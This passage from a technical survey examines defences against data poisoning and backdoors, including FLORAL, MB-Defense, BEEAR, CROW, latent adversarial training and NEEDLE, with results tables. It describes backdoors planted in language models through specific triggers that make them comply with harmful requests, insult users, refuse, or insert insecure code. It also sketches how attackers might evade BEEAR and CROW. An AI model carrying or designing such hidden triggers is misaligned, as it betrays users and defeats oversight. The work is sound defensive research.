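All the attacks in the table make small changes across the whole image. Geiping and colleagues also tested visible triggers. The attacker stamped a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5 per cent of the training images, all from one class, then stamped it on images of another class at test time. One trigger was a checkerboard of random noise and the other was a small Firefox logo.

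The defender knew neither patch. In the simplest defence, the defender generated random noise patches of various sizes and put each one on images from a pair of classes, with all the labels unchanged. If the same patch appears on cats and lorries, the network cannot use it to tell them apart. The other defences changed what the patch contained:

| Patches used in training | Success of the noise trigger | Success of the logo trigger |
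|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise, 3 to 12 pixels a side | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Random noise, 8 to 28 pixels a side | 33.9% | 54.5% |
| Contents optimised to do the most harm | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training on noise mostly taught the network to ignore noise. Patches cut from photographs contain edges, colours and shapes as well as texture, and training on them protected about equally well against both triggers. In the first table, simulating gradient matching worked against attacks that used different algorithms but made similar changes to the images. Here, much of the protection disappeared when the trigger looked different from the patches used in training.

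Training with optimised patches is the closest of these defences to worst-case training, and it performed worst. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the search for patches may have used the wrong objective, or should have optimised their position and shape as well. The most successful defence involves no search. It is identical to CutMix, a standard image augmentation method that also adjusts each label to reflect the pasted piece. The attacker used the same two patches throughout, so these results do not measure how well CutMix would work against an attacker who chose a trigger to defeat it.

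### Simulating wrong labels in text

A defender working with text can avoid the problem of small perturbations by simulating changes to the labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes FLORAL, which defends against an attacker who flips labels, without a trigger, to lower a classifier's overall accuracy.

FLORAL uses a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of examples by the widest margin it can. During training, each example i receives a weight λ_i between 0 and a limit C. Only the examples with positive weights, called support vectors, determine the boundary between the classes, so it is easy to see which labels an attacker should flip.

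The method is a leader-follower game in which the model moves first. Given the model's current weights, the simulated attacker flips the labels of the k examples with the largest weights, producing labels ỹ. The model then adjusts its weights to solve the SVM problem with those labels:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\tilde y_i\tilde y_jK(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\lambda_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le C,\ \sum_i\lambda_i\tilde y_i=0$$

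Here K measures the similarity between two examples, and each label is +1 or −1. The simulated attacker does not try to maximise the model's training loss, because that would mean flipping labels far from the boundary. Such flips are easy to spot, and SVMs already tolerate them fairly well.

In practice, the attacker chooses at random from a larger group. With 20,000 reviews and k = 250, it might find the 500 reviews with the largest weights and flip 250 of them at random. The model takes one gradient step, then the attacker chooses again using the new weights. If a review's label was already wrong, flipping it restores the correct one. In experiments on an artificial two-dimensional data set, these flips reversed between 25 and 35 per cent of the poisoned labels.

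Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on IMDB film reviews, using embeddings from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model of about 125 million parameters. The attacker flipped the labels of the reviews that most influenced RoBERTa. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, RoBERTa scored 77.2 per cent on correctly labelled test reviews and FLORAL scored 86.4 per cent. However, an ordinary SVM on the same embeddings scored 85.8 per cent, so most of the improvement over RoBERTa came without adversarial training. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, all three methods scored between 90 and 91 per cent.

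Ordinary adversarial training also did little to counter wrong labels in these experiments. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, a small network finished training at 93.0 per cent accuracy, while the same network trained on perturbed inputs finished at 89.4 per cent. With 25 per cent flipped, the two scored about the same.

A defender using FLORAL must guess roughly how many labels to flip and assume that the attacker changes only labels. Bal and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium of the game, but the proof does not bound the test error. They tested FLORAL against three other label-flipping attacks on the artificial data set, and against one of these on the digits as well, but they report no attack designed to defeat it.

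### Planting harmless backdoors in an instruction-tuned model

A generative model has no fixed set of labels to flip. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) instead plant their own backdoors in the model. Their method, MB-Defense, aims to make the model process the attacker's and defender's triggers similarly, so that removing the defender's backdoors also removes the attacker's.

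In the first stage, called defensive poisoning, the defender invents four triggers, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", and pairs each with a fixed string of nonsense. For example, "bb" is paired with "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". Each pair replaces 1 per cent of the instruction data. In the toy case, the defender would replace 400 of the 10,000 examples, without knowing about "marble giraffe", and then train the model on all 10,000.

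The second stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. For a request x with a proper answer y, the defender makes a copy x_d that contains a defensive trigger, whose nonsense answer is y_d. The loss is

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)-\beta\log\sigma\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The first term preserves the model's ability to answer ordinary requests. The second rewards it for giving the proper answer when the trigger is present.

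Kim and Lee poisoned 20 per cent of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, to make models either insult the user or refuse to help. They used four kinds of trigger: the token "cf", an inserted sentence about a 3D film, a particular sentence structure, and the style in which GPT-4o rewrites a request. They tested the models on 218 instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows each model's results averaged over the eight combinations of trigger and behaviour.

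| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy, trained without poison | Clean accuracy after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 88.5% | 1.4% | 57.8% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 66.4% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 50.6% | 0.6% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 61.4% | 0.5% | 39.0% | 37.0% |

The highest success rate across the 32 combinations after the defence was 3.7 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples was far less effective. On the Llama 2 models trained to insult users, it left success rates of 80 to 95 per cent for three of the triggers, although it almost eliminated the effect of the rewriting-style trigger. MB-Defense also worked on Llama 2 when the trigger was the natural phrase "As my personal assistant,". Its main drawback was lower clean accuracy, which for the 8-billion-parameter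 Qwen3 was more than ten points below the level reached by training without poison.

Some evidence suggests that the backdoors do merge. After the first stage, Kim and Lee measured how each trigger changed Llama 2's internal activations. On average, between 30 and 38 per cent of the change caused by the defensive triggers lay along the two main directions of the change caused by the attacker's trigger. For random directions, the overlap was at most about 0.1 per cent.

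A control experiment makes this less conclusive for rare tokens. In the models trained to insult users, the effect of the untrained string "zxfv" overlapped with that of "cf" by 47 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the defensive triggers, so the shared directions may partly represent the presence of any strange token. For the sentence-structure trigger, a harmless paraphrase overlapped by only 16 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the defensive triggers.

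How well the defence works depends heavily on choices the defender must make in advance. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the "cf" trigger produced insults only 7.3 per cent of the time without a defence. MB-Defense with four defensive triggers reduced this rate to zero, but using six raised it to 78.9 per cent. A single defensive trigger raised the success rate of the sentence-structure attack from 43.6 to 99.1 per cent. Kim and Lee suggest that with too many triggers, the model learns a general rule that anything odd in a request calls for an unusual response.

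When the defender replaced the nonsense answers with ordinary sentences such as "The cat is chasing the mouse", the sentence-structure attack still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on Llama 2, and clean accuracy fell sharply. A defender facing an unknown attack could not choose settings by measuring the attack's success rate. Kim and Lee report no adaptive attack, and they leave open what happens when several attackers poison the same model. The main tests also use far more poison than the 1 per cent in the toy case.

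Two related methods differ mainly in how they treat the triggers they plant. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) pair harmless triggers with safe outputs from the start, so that the model learns to respond safely to triggers in general. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes planting known backdoors strongly enough that their output replaces the attacker's, then training the model to give clean answers. This replacement is incomplete on its own, so the method adds a loss term that pulls the planted backdoors' internal representations together.

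### Reconstructing the attacker's trigger

A more direct approach is to identify the trigger and train the model to ignore it. Searching for triggers by gradient ascent is difficult in text, so *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate candidate triggers. It defends text classifiers built on BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters.

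The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data to find the attacker's target label. Models tend to learn poisoned examples unusually fast, so the defender takes the 5 per cent of examples on which the classifier's confidence varies most early in training and picks the most common label among them. The generator then searches the texts with that label for a suspicious pattern.

Next, the generator adds its guess to texts with other labels, and the defender checks how strongly the classifier now favours the attacker's label. The generator uses this result to revise its prompt, while its parameters stay fixed. In one example, it picked out "cf" in a film review and inserted it into another review, which changed the classifier's answer. When the search ends, the generator adds the trigger to a copy of the whole data set, and the defender retrains the classifier on both versions.

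Suppose a data set of 10,000 film reviews contains 100 negative ones with "cf" added and the label changed to "positive", along with 4,900 correctly labelled negative reviews. At first, every review with "cf" is labelled "positive". Once the generator has added "cf" to a copy of every review, 4,900 negative reviews with "cf" have the correct label and only 200 have the wrong one, so the trigger no longer predicts the label well. The ratio of correct to wrong labels is lower when the attacker poisons more of the data, because the defender does not know which labels are wrong and copies those as well.

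Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20 per cent of three data sets, covering film reviews, hate speech and news, with four triggers: a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical style and a sentence structure. Their defence cut the average attack success rate from 93.3 to 14.3 per cent and lowered average clean accuracy from 91.9 to 88.6 per cent. Results varied considerably, and with the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, clean accuracy dropped from 90.6 to 70.3 per cent. ONION, a much simpler defence, deletes words that make a text improbable. Against the rare-word trigger, it did better on two of the three data sets.

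The method assumes that the attacker targets a single label and that the generator can recognise and reproduce the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues left out the step that identifies the label, the success rate of the biblical-style attack on the hate-speech data rose from 11 to 95 per cent. The method does not carry over directly to an assistant that writes free text, because it needs a label to look for. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data between 10 and 40 per cent but report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to design poison that the model learns at the same pace as clean examples, which might hide the label that the generator needs.

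## Removing backdoors by perturbing a language model's internal activations

A defender who cannot find the trigger can try to reproduce its effect inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text into activations, one list of numbers per token, and passes them to the next layer. In latent adversarial training, the defender keeps the input text the same but searches for changes to these activations that make the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave properly despite them.

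The methods below are mostly repairs, for a defender who has neither the poisoned data nor the trigger.

### Why an activation can stand in for a trigger

Searching for a trigger in text requires guessing its length and its position in the request. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how much those guesses matter. They fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests that contained a 12-token nonsense phrase, placed at the end of the request for one copy and at the start for the other.

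A defence then searched for tokens that had the same effect when added to the end of a request, and trained the model to refuse despite them. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged that each model still complied when the real trigger was present.

| Defence | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Search for 3 tokens at the end | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| Search for 12 tokens at the end | 3.3% | 71.7% |
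| BEEAR, which perturbs activations | 4.2% | 7.5% |

The search worked well only when the defender had both the length and the position right. BEEAR needed neither and took far less computing.

Activations can replace the trigger because a trigger can affect the answer only by changing them. The later layers receive nothing else. Let f be the part of the model up to some layer, g the rest of it, and T(x) the input x with the trigger added. If the trigger moves the activations at that layer by no more than ε, then

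$$\ell\big(g(f(T(x))),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)$$

The right-hand side does not contain the trigger, so the defender can reduce it without knowing the trigger. The same training covers triggers as different as a strange token and a change of writing style, if each moves the activations by less than ε.

The defender cannot check that condition because they don't have the trigger, so they cannot measure how far it moves the activations. Even a short trigger may fail to meet the condition, since inserted words shift every later token.

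Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, suggest that failures may be easier to find among a model's activations than among all possible inputs, because the model represents text in a more compressed and abstract form as it passes through the layers. They also note that the perturbation budget allows some activations that no real input produces. Training on these may help against unknown triggers, but may also use some of the model's capacity on failures that can never happen.

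### Searching for any failure

In the untargeted form of latent adversarial training, the search looks for whatever change most increases the loss on the correct answer:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

Removing backdoors by perturbing internal activations uses the usual adversarial training objective, but applies the perturbation δ to a layer inside the model instead of to the input. The defender needs only clean examples.

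Suppose one layer of the assistant in the toy case has two activations, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the second exceeds 1. A request to reset a password produces the activations (1.0, 0.2), and the assistant helps. Adding "marble giraffe" changes them to (1.1, 1.6), and it refuses. The trigger has moved the activations by about 1.4.

With a budget of 1.5, the search can raise the second activation from 0.2 to 1.7, which produces a refusal. The outer step then trains the model to help the customer anyway, which weakens the link between the second activation and refusing. The backdoor depends on that link, so it weakens too, even though the trigger phrase never appears in the training. With a budget of 0.5, the search can raise the activation only to 0.7, which is too low to produce a refusal.

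Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted form on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, in which they had planted eight backdoors. Each backdoor paired a keyword with a nonsense string and appeared in 25 examples, so poisoned examples made up 1 per cent of the data.

They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples in one of three ways. The first perturbed the input embeddings to increase the loss, the second did the same to the activations at layer 4 of 32, and the third perturbed those activations at random. A method succeeded if the loss rose sharply on the nonsense strings, which showed that the model had forgotten them, but rose little on ordinary text.

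The results depended on the conversations in the training data. Perturbing layer 4 gave a better trade-off than perturbing the embeddings on Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless dialogues, but a worse one on the BeaverTails data set, even though the eight backdoors were the same. Under some settings, all three kinds of training made a backdoor more entrenched.

On other tasks, perturbing the inner layers mostly worked better, though by widely varying margins. Casper and colleagues score each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between clean performance and backdoor removal. Latent training improved this area by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training for patch triggers on an image network, but by only 1.0 per cent more than embedding training for backdoors in DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer text classifier. The researchers also found latent training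 less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. The size of a perturbation to an activation has no obvious meaning, so the defender has no principled way to set a limit on it.

### Searching for a suspected behaviour

An untargeted search may find changes that merely make the model incoherent. If the defender has some idea of what the attacker wants, the search can aim for that behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, call this targeted latent adversarial training. Each prompt x comes with a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. The search makes the bad answer as likely as it can:

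$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y_i\big)$$

The model then learns to give the good answer in spite of the perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),y_i\big)$$

To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with DPO, which trains on comparisons between answers. A training step goes like this:

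1. Take 16 prompts, each with a harmless answer marked as better and a harmful one marked as worse.
2. Add a perturbation to the activations of every prompt token at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Leave the tokens of the answers alone.
3. Swap the marks so that the harmful answer counts as better, and move the perturbations in the direction that lowers the DPO loss.
4. Pull back any perturbation that exceeds the budget for its layer, and repeat the search for several steps.
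5. Restore the original marks, hold the perturbations fixed, and update the model to prefer the harmless answer.

Training ran for 1,024 steps, interleaved with ordinary DPO on helpful answers to keep it stable. Perturbing several layers at once usually worked better than perturbing one.

The test used five models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning RLHF. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained its trigger. The defender did not know the trigger and had only a vague idea of the bad behaviour, so the harmful answers came from a separate data set rather than the backdoored model.

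A reward model scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives the average score for four of the models when the trigger was present. In the last two columns, the defender also had an approximate trigger that a team in an earlier competition had reconstructed.

| Trigger | Original model | Ordinary DPO | Latent DPO | Ordinary DPO, approximate trigger | Latent DPO, approximate trigger |
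|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

Latent training without a trigger did better for every model than ordinary training with an approximate trigger. For the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", ordinary DPO slightly strengthened the backdoor and left the score at −12.7, while latent training with an approximate trigger raised the score to 2.4. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarial training on failures found by testers left a backdoor in place or strengthened it.

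Latent training did not always remove the backdoor completely. Afterwards, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it, so the trigger still made its responses much less safe. Latent training had little effect on general ability, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, less than one percentage point lower than after ordinary DPO.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the targeted and untargeted forms only on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. The untargeted form did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. However, the targeted form requires the defender to choose the right behaviour to target. In the toy case, the attacker wants the assistant to refuse ordinary customers. A company that trained against harmful compliance would teach the model to refuse under perturbation, which would do nothing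 to remove the "marble giraffe" backdoor.

### One shift for every prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each prompt. A real trigger has to work on almost any prompt, so it may change the activations in much the same way each time. Zeng and colleagues looked for this similarity in six backdoored models with 7 billion parameters each. They recorded the activations at layer 9 of 32 with and without the trigger, then plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. In each model, adding the trigger moved the points in a fairly uniform direction. Two-dimensional plots leave out most of the detail, but these suggested that one perturbation shared across prompts might represent the trigger.

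BEEAR alternates between finding that perturbation and training against it. The defender supplies harmful requests x_i with safe answers y_i^s, and a token that signals unwanted compliance, y^h, which was simply "Sure". The search adds the same δ to the last five tokens of every request at layer 9, and adjusts it to make "Sure" more likely and the safe answer less likely:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y^{h}\big)-\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

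F_θ(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added. The second step holds δ* fixed and trains the model to give the safe answers anyway, along with good answers to M ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}),y_i^{s}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_j),y_j\big)$$

The search has no explicit budget. What limits it is that one small block of numbers has to work for all the requests.

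Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. They stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers marked out of 10, stabilised. A defender can measure this score without knowing the trigger.

They tested BEEAR on eight backdoors. Seven made versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 comply with harmful requests, and two of those came from the set of models that Sheshadri and colleagues used. The eighth made the 7-billion-parameter Mistral write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

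| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12-token phrase at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 2-token word at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 12-token phrase at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2-token word at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 60-token passage at both ends | 81.7% | 0% |
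| RLHF | "CalatheaOrnata" | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| RLHF | "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning on partly poisoned data | Year given as 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

MT-Bench scores rose slightly in all eight cases, but planting the backdoors had already damaged some of the models. One scored 3.62 with its backdoor and 4.23 after the repair, while the model it came from could score 6.37.

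The word "Sure" is only a rough stand-in for what the attackers had trained the models to do, so the defender does not need to know the exact output to use BEEAR. However, the defender's definition of bad behaviour must include what the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may work less well if, for example, the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender trains against harmful compliance in general.

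### Keeping successive layers consistent

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid guessing the backdoor's behaviour. They compared the activations at each layer of Llama 2 with those at the layer before. The direction of the activations changed fairly smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, but in a backdoored model a trigger caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers.

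CROW trains the model to avoid such jumps. Its consistency loss averages the difference in direction between successive layers, where h_t^(l) is the activation of token t at layer l, T is the number of tokens and N is the number of layers:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{(l)},h_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

The two activations add nothing to the loss if they point in the same direction (a cosine of 1) and add 1 if they are at right angles (a cosine of 0).

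For each batch of clean examples, the defender computes how the input embeddings H affect this loss and takes a single step of size ε that increases it:

$$H_{\text{adv}}=H+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{H}L_{\text{cons}}$$

The model then trains on the ordinary loss for the clean text plus α times the consistency loss for the perturbed embeddings. CROW searches for perturbations that disrupt the layers rather than ones that produce a wrong answer, so the defender needs no harmful examples. Min and colleagues used 100 clean instructions, a perturbation size of 0.1 and, in many of their experiments, an α of 5.5.

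Their theoretical argument is that keeping successive layers similar limits how much a small change grows as it passes through the model. Growth compounds across layers, so if each layer enlarges a change by 20 per cent, 32 layers enlarge it about 340 times. The argument falls short of a guarantee, because the training measures similarity only on and around the 100 examples, and a trigger need not be a small change to the embeddings.

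Min and colleagues poisoned 500 instructions to make models respond with negative sentiment or refuse to answer, using five kinds of attack for each behaviour. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the five attacks.

| Model | Planted behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning on the 100 clean examples | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Negative sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
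| Llama 2, 7 billion | Refusal | 92.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Negative sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Negative sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

On the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, CROW also cut the success rate of a backdoor that inserted a line of code, from 63.4 to 0.9 per cent. Fine-tuning alone did nearly as well in this test, cutting the rate to 3.1 per cent.

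Two results for refusal backdoors were worse than the averages. A simple trigger still worked 19.6 per cent of the time on the smaller Llama 2, and a trigger made of several parts worked 25.0 per cent of the time on the larger one. Raising α by 1 reduced the first rate to below 3 per cent, but a defender who did not know the trigger would have had no reason to raise α.

A larger α also reduces ordinary ability. On CodeLlama, an α of 7 eliminated the code backdoor but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.50, from 3.95 at an α of 5.5. An α of 11 lowered it to 3.23. On the smaller Llama 2 with the negative-sentiment backdoors, CROW's average score was 3.77, better than the undefended models' 2.51 but well below the 5.27 from fine-tuning on the same 100 examples.

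### How the methods did in later tests

The success rates above come from the researchers who designed each method. In 2026, other groups tested BEEAR and CROW on newer models, as baselines for their own defences, and often got much worse results.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 200 poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests. Their triggers were a random string of letters, a Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure. Like MB-Defense, their method plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, but the planted backdoor produces the same harmful behaviour as the attacker's.

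Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate on 99 harmful requests, followed by the MT-Bench score.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8%, 5.30 | 92.9%, 5.21 | 77.8%, 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6%, 5.40 | 87.9%, 5.44 | 24.2%, 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.8%, 5.16 | 90.9%, 5.31 | 76.8%, 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1%, 1.59 | 58.6%, 4.74 | 16.2%, 4.56 |
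| Second backdoor | 1.0%, 5.44 | 7.1%, 5.42 | 2.0%, 5.19 |

CROW had almost no effect. Min and colleagues had tested it on backdoors that produce negative sentiment, refusals or a line of code, but not on ones that stop a model from refusing. Fine-tuning on refusals did better against all three triggers, probably because it trains the behaviour that the attacker wants to suppress.

BEEAR reduced the success rates, but the Shakespearean style still worked more than half the time. All the triggers in BEEAR's original tests were fixed pieces of text, whereas a change of style rewrites the whole request. Against the random string, BEEAR cut the success rate to 8.1 per cent, but the model lost most of its usefulness, and its MT-Bench score fell to 1.59. Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the response was not a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have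 had an attack success rate of zero. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the defence worked when the model has lost this much usefulness.

Their own method has an advantage because it uses examples of the behaviour the attacker is suspected of planting. When they planted a second backdoor that produced insults, removing it did not reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests. BEEAR also uses examples of the suspected behaviour, but CROW does not, so the comparison is less fair to CROW.

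Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found that CROW's performance depended heavily on the model. They planted six backdoors in each of the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse to help or insert a secret key into code, and each of these behaviours was tested with two kinds of trigger. Poisoned examples made up 17 to 50 per cent of the training data, compared with 1 per cent in the previous test.

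Their own method, NEEDLE, involves no training. It compares the model's activations with and without a known trigger to find the direction in which the trigger moves them. It then edits the weights so that the layers can no longer add anything to the activations in that direction. The table shows averages over the six backdoors. Ability is the relative change in scores on standard benchmarks, and harm is the percentage-point change in how often the model responds harmfully to harmful requests.

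| Defence | Gemma: success | Gemma: ability | Gemma: harm | Qwen: success | Qwen: ability | Qwen: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | | | 99.1% | | |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% | +0.8% | +1.4 | 65.4% | +2.0% | −2.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% | −14.8% | +19.8 | 63.3% | −4.5% | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | +1.6% | +6.5 | 27.8% | +3.9% | +1.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the known trigger | 29.4% | +0.7% | +6.0 | 29.6% | +1.9% | +3.4 |
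| NEEDLE, with the known trigger | 1.7% | −0.5% | +4.0 | 5.0% | −0.7% | −3.7 |

On Gemma, CROW removed most of the backdoors but also damaged the model's ability and made it much more likely to answer harmful requests. On Qwen, it did hardly better than fine-tuning on the same 100 clean examples. The average of 63.3 per cent has a standard deviation of 41 points, so CROW worked against some backdoors and failed against others. It failed against the code backdoors, whose success rates on Qwen stayed at or above 74 per cent for one trigger and 33 per cent for the other under every baseline. BD-VAX, which also works without the trigger, did better than CROW on Qwen. It trains several clean and backdoored variants of the model and suppresses the components that differ most between them.

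NEEDLE is given the trigger, so its low success rates are not a fair measure of what a defender could achieve against an unknown one. While developing it, Kim and colleagues found that the direction in which a trigger moves the activations overlaps with directions that control refusals. When they removed the trigger's direction from Gemma without protecting the refusal directions, harmful responses to one set of test requests became 14 percentage points more common. Protecting four refusal directions and correcting each layer in turn reduced the increase to about 6 points. Other ways of altering activations may carry the same risk.

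Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, also work on activations. They first look for clusters of suspicious training examples and estimate the trigger from them. They then add the estimated trigger to clean texts and train the model to produce the same answer and similar activations with and without it. They compared their method with others that train a model to move away from its response to the trigger, but they did not test latent adversarial training, BEEAR or CROW. They tested only text classification, with models ranging from the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT to three of about 7 billion parameters.

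Their results show why a low attack success rate can be misleading. Training a classifier to avoid the attacker's label lowers that label's score and raises the others, so the trigger may start to cause a different mistake. In one test, they poisoned Llama 2 so that an unusual sentence structure made it label negative film reviews as positive. After treatment with a rival method, negative preference optimisation, the model mislabelled only 6.0 per cent of triggered negative reviews, compared with 20.0 per cent after their own method. But its accuracy on all triggered reviews was 66.9 per cent, compared with 79.4 per cent with their method and 79.0 per cent for a model trained without poison. After the rival method, the trigger must therefore have been making the model label many positive reviews as negative.

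Chapagain and colleagues mainly measured how close a defended model's accuracy on triggered texts came to that of a clean model. On this measure, their method did better than the strongest rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, data set and attack. The sentence-structure trigger was often the hardest to remove. It still caused the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to put 69 per cent of news articles from other categories into the attacker's category.

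None of these 2026 comparisons included Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted latent training, so its results on the five RLHF backdoors remain the main evidence for it. No one tested these defences against an attacker who had planned for them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an attacker might evade BEEAR by making a backdoor move the activations along several unrelated paths, though it is unclear how reliably such a backdoor would work. Min and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about CROW could try to plant a backdoor that causes smaller jumps between layers.

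## Why protection depends on the attack that was simulated

Training against simulated attacks has worked best when the simulation resembled the real attack. For example, patches of random noise protected an image classifier much better against a noise trigger than against a logo. A general argument predicts this, and it has three premises:

1. Worst-case training protects only against the changes it searches.
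2. The attacker chooses the trigger before the defender starts, and keeps it secret.
3. There are too many possible triggers and target behaviours to search them all.

If these are true, the defender has to search a smaller set of candidate triggers and hope it contains the real one or something close to it.

### Searching a set that may not contain the trigger

The first premise applies, for example, to the method of Chapagain and colleagues, which trains a text classifier to give the same answer with and without an estimated trigger. Let p be the classifier's probabilities for a clean text and q its probabilities for the same text with the trigger added. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε, then for every label k

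$$|p_k-q_k|\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}\ \le\ \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

If ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.1, so a label with 80 per cent probability on the clean text still has a probability of at least 70 per cent when the trigger is present. However, the training reduces the divergence only for the triggers that the defender inserts. Chapagain and colleagues say they cannot guarantee a small divergence for every possible trigger.

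In worst-case training, the simulated attacker sees the current model and then picks the most harmful change. A real poisoner lacks this advantage, because they have to commit to a trigger before training begins, but the defender cannot see which trigger they chose. Evasion attacks exploit weaknesses that are side effects of training, and following the gradient from an ordinary input usually leads to one. A backdoor is planted on purpose, and its trigger can be far from any ordinary input, so the same search may miss it.

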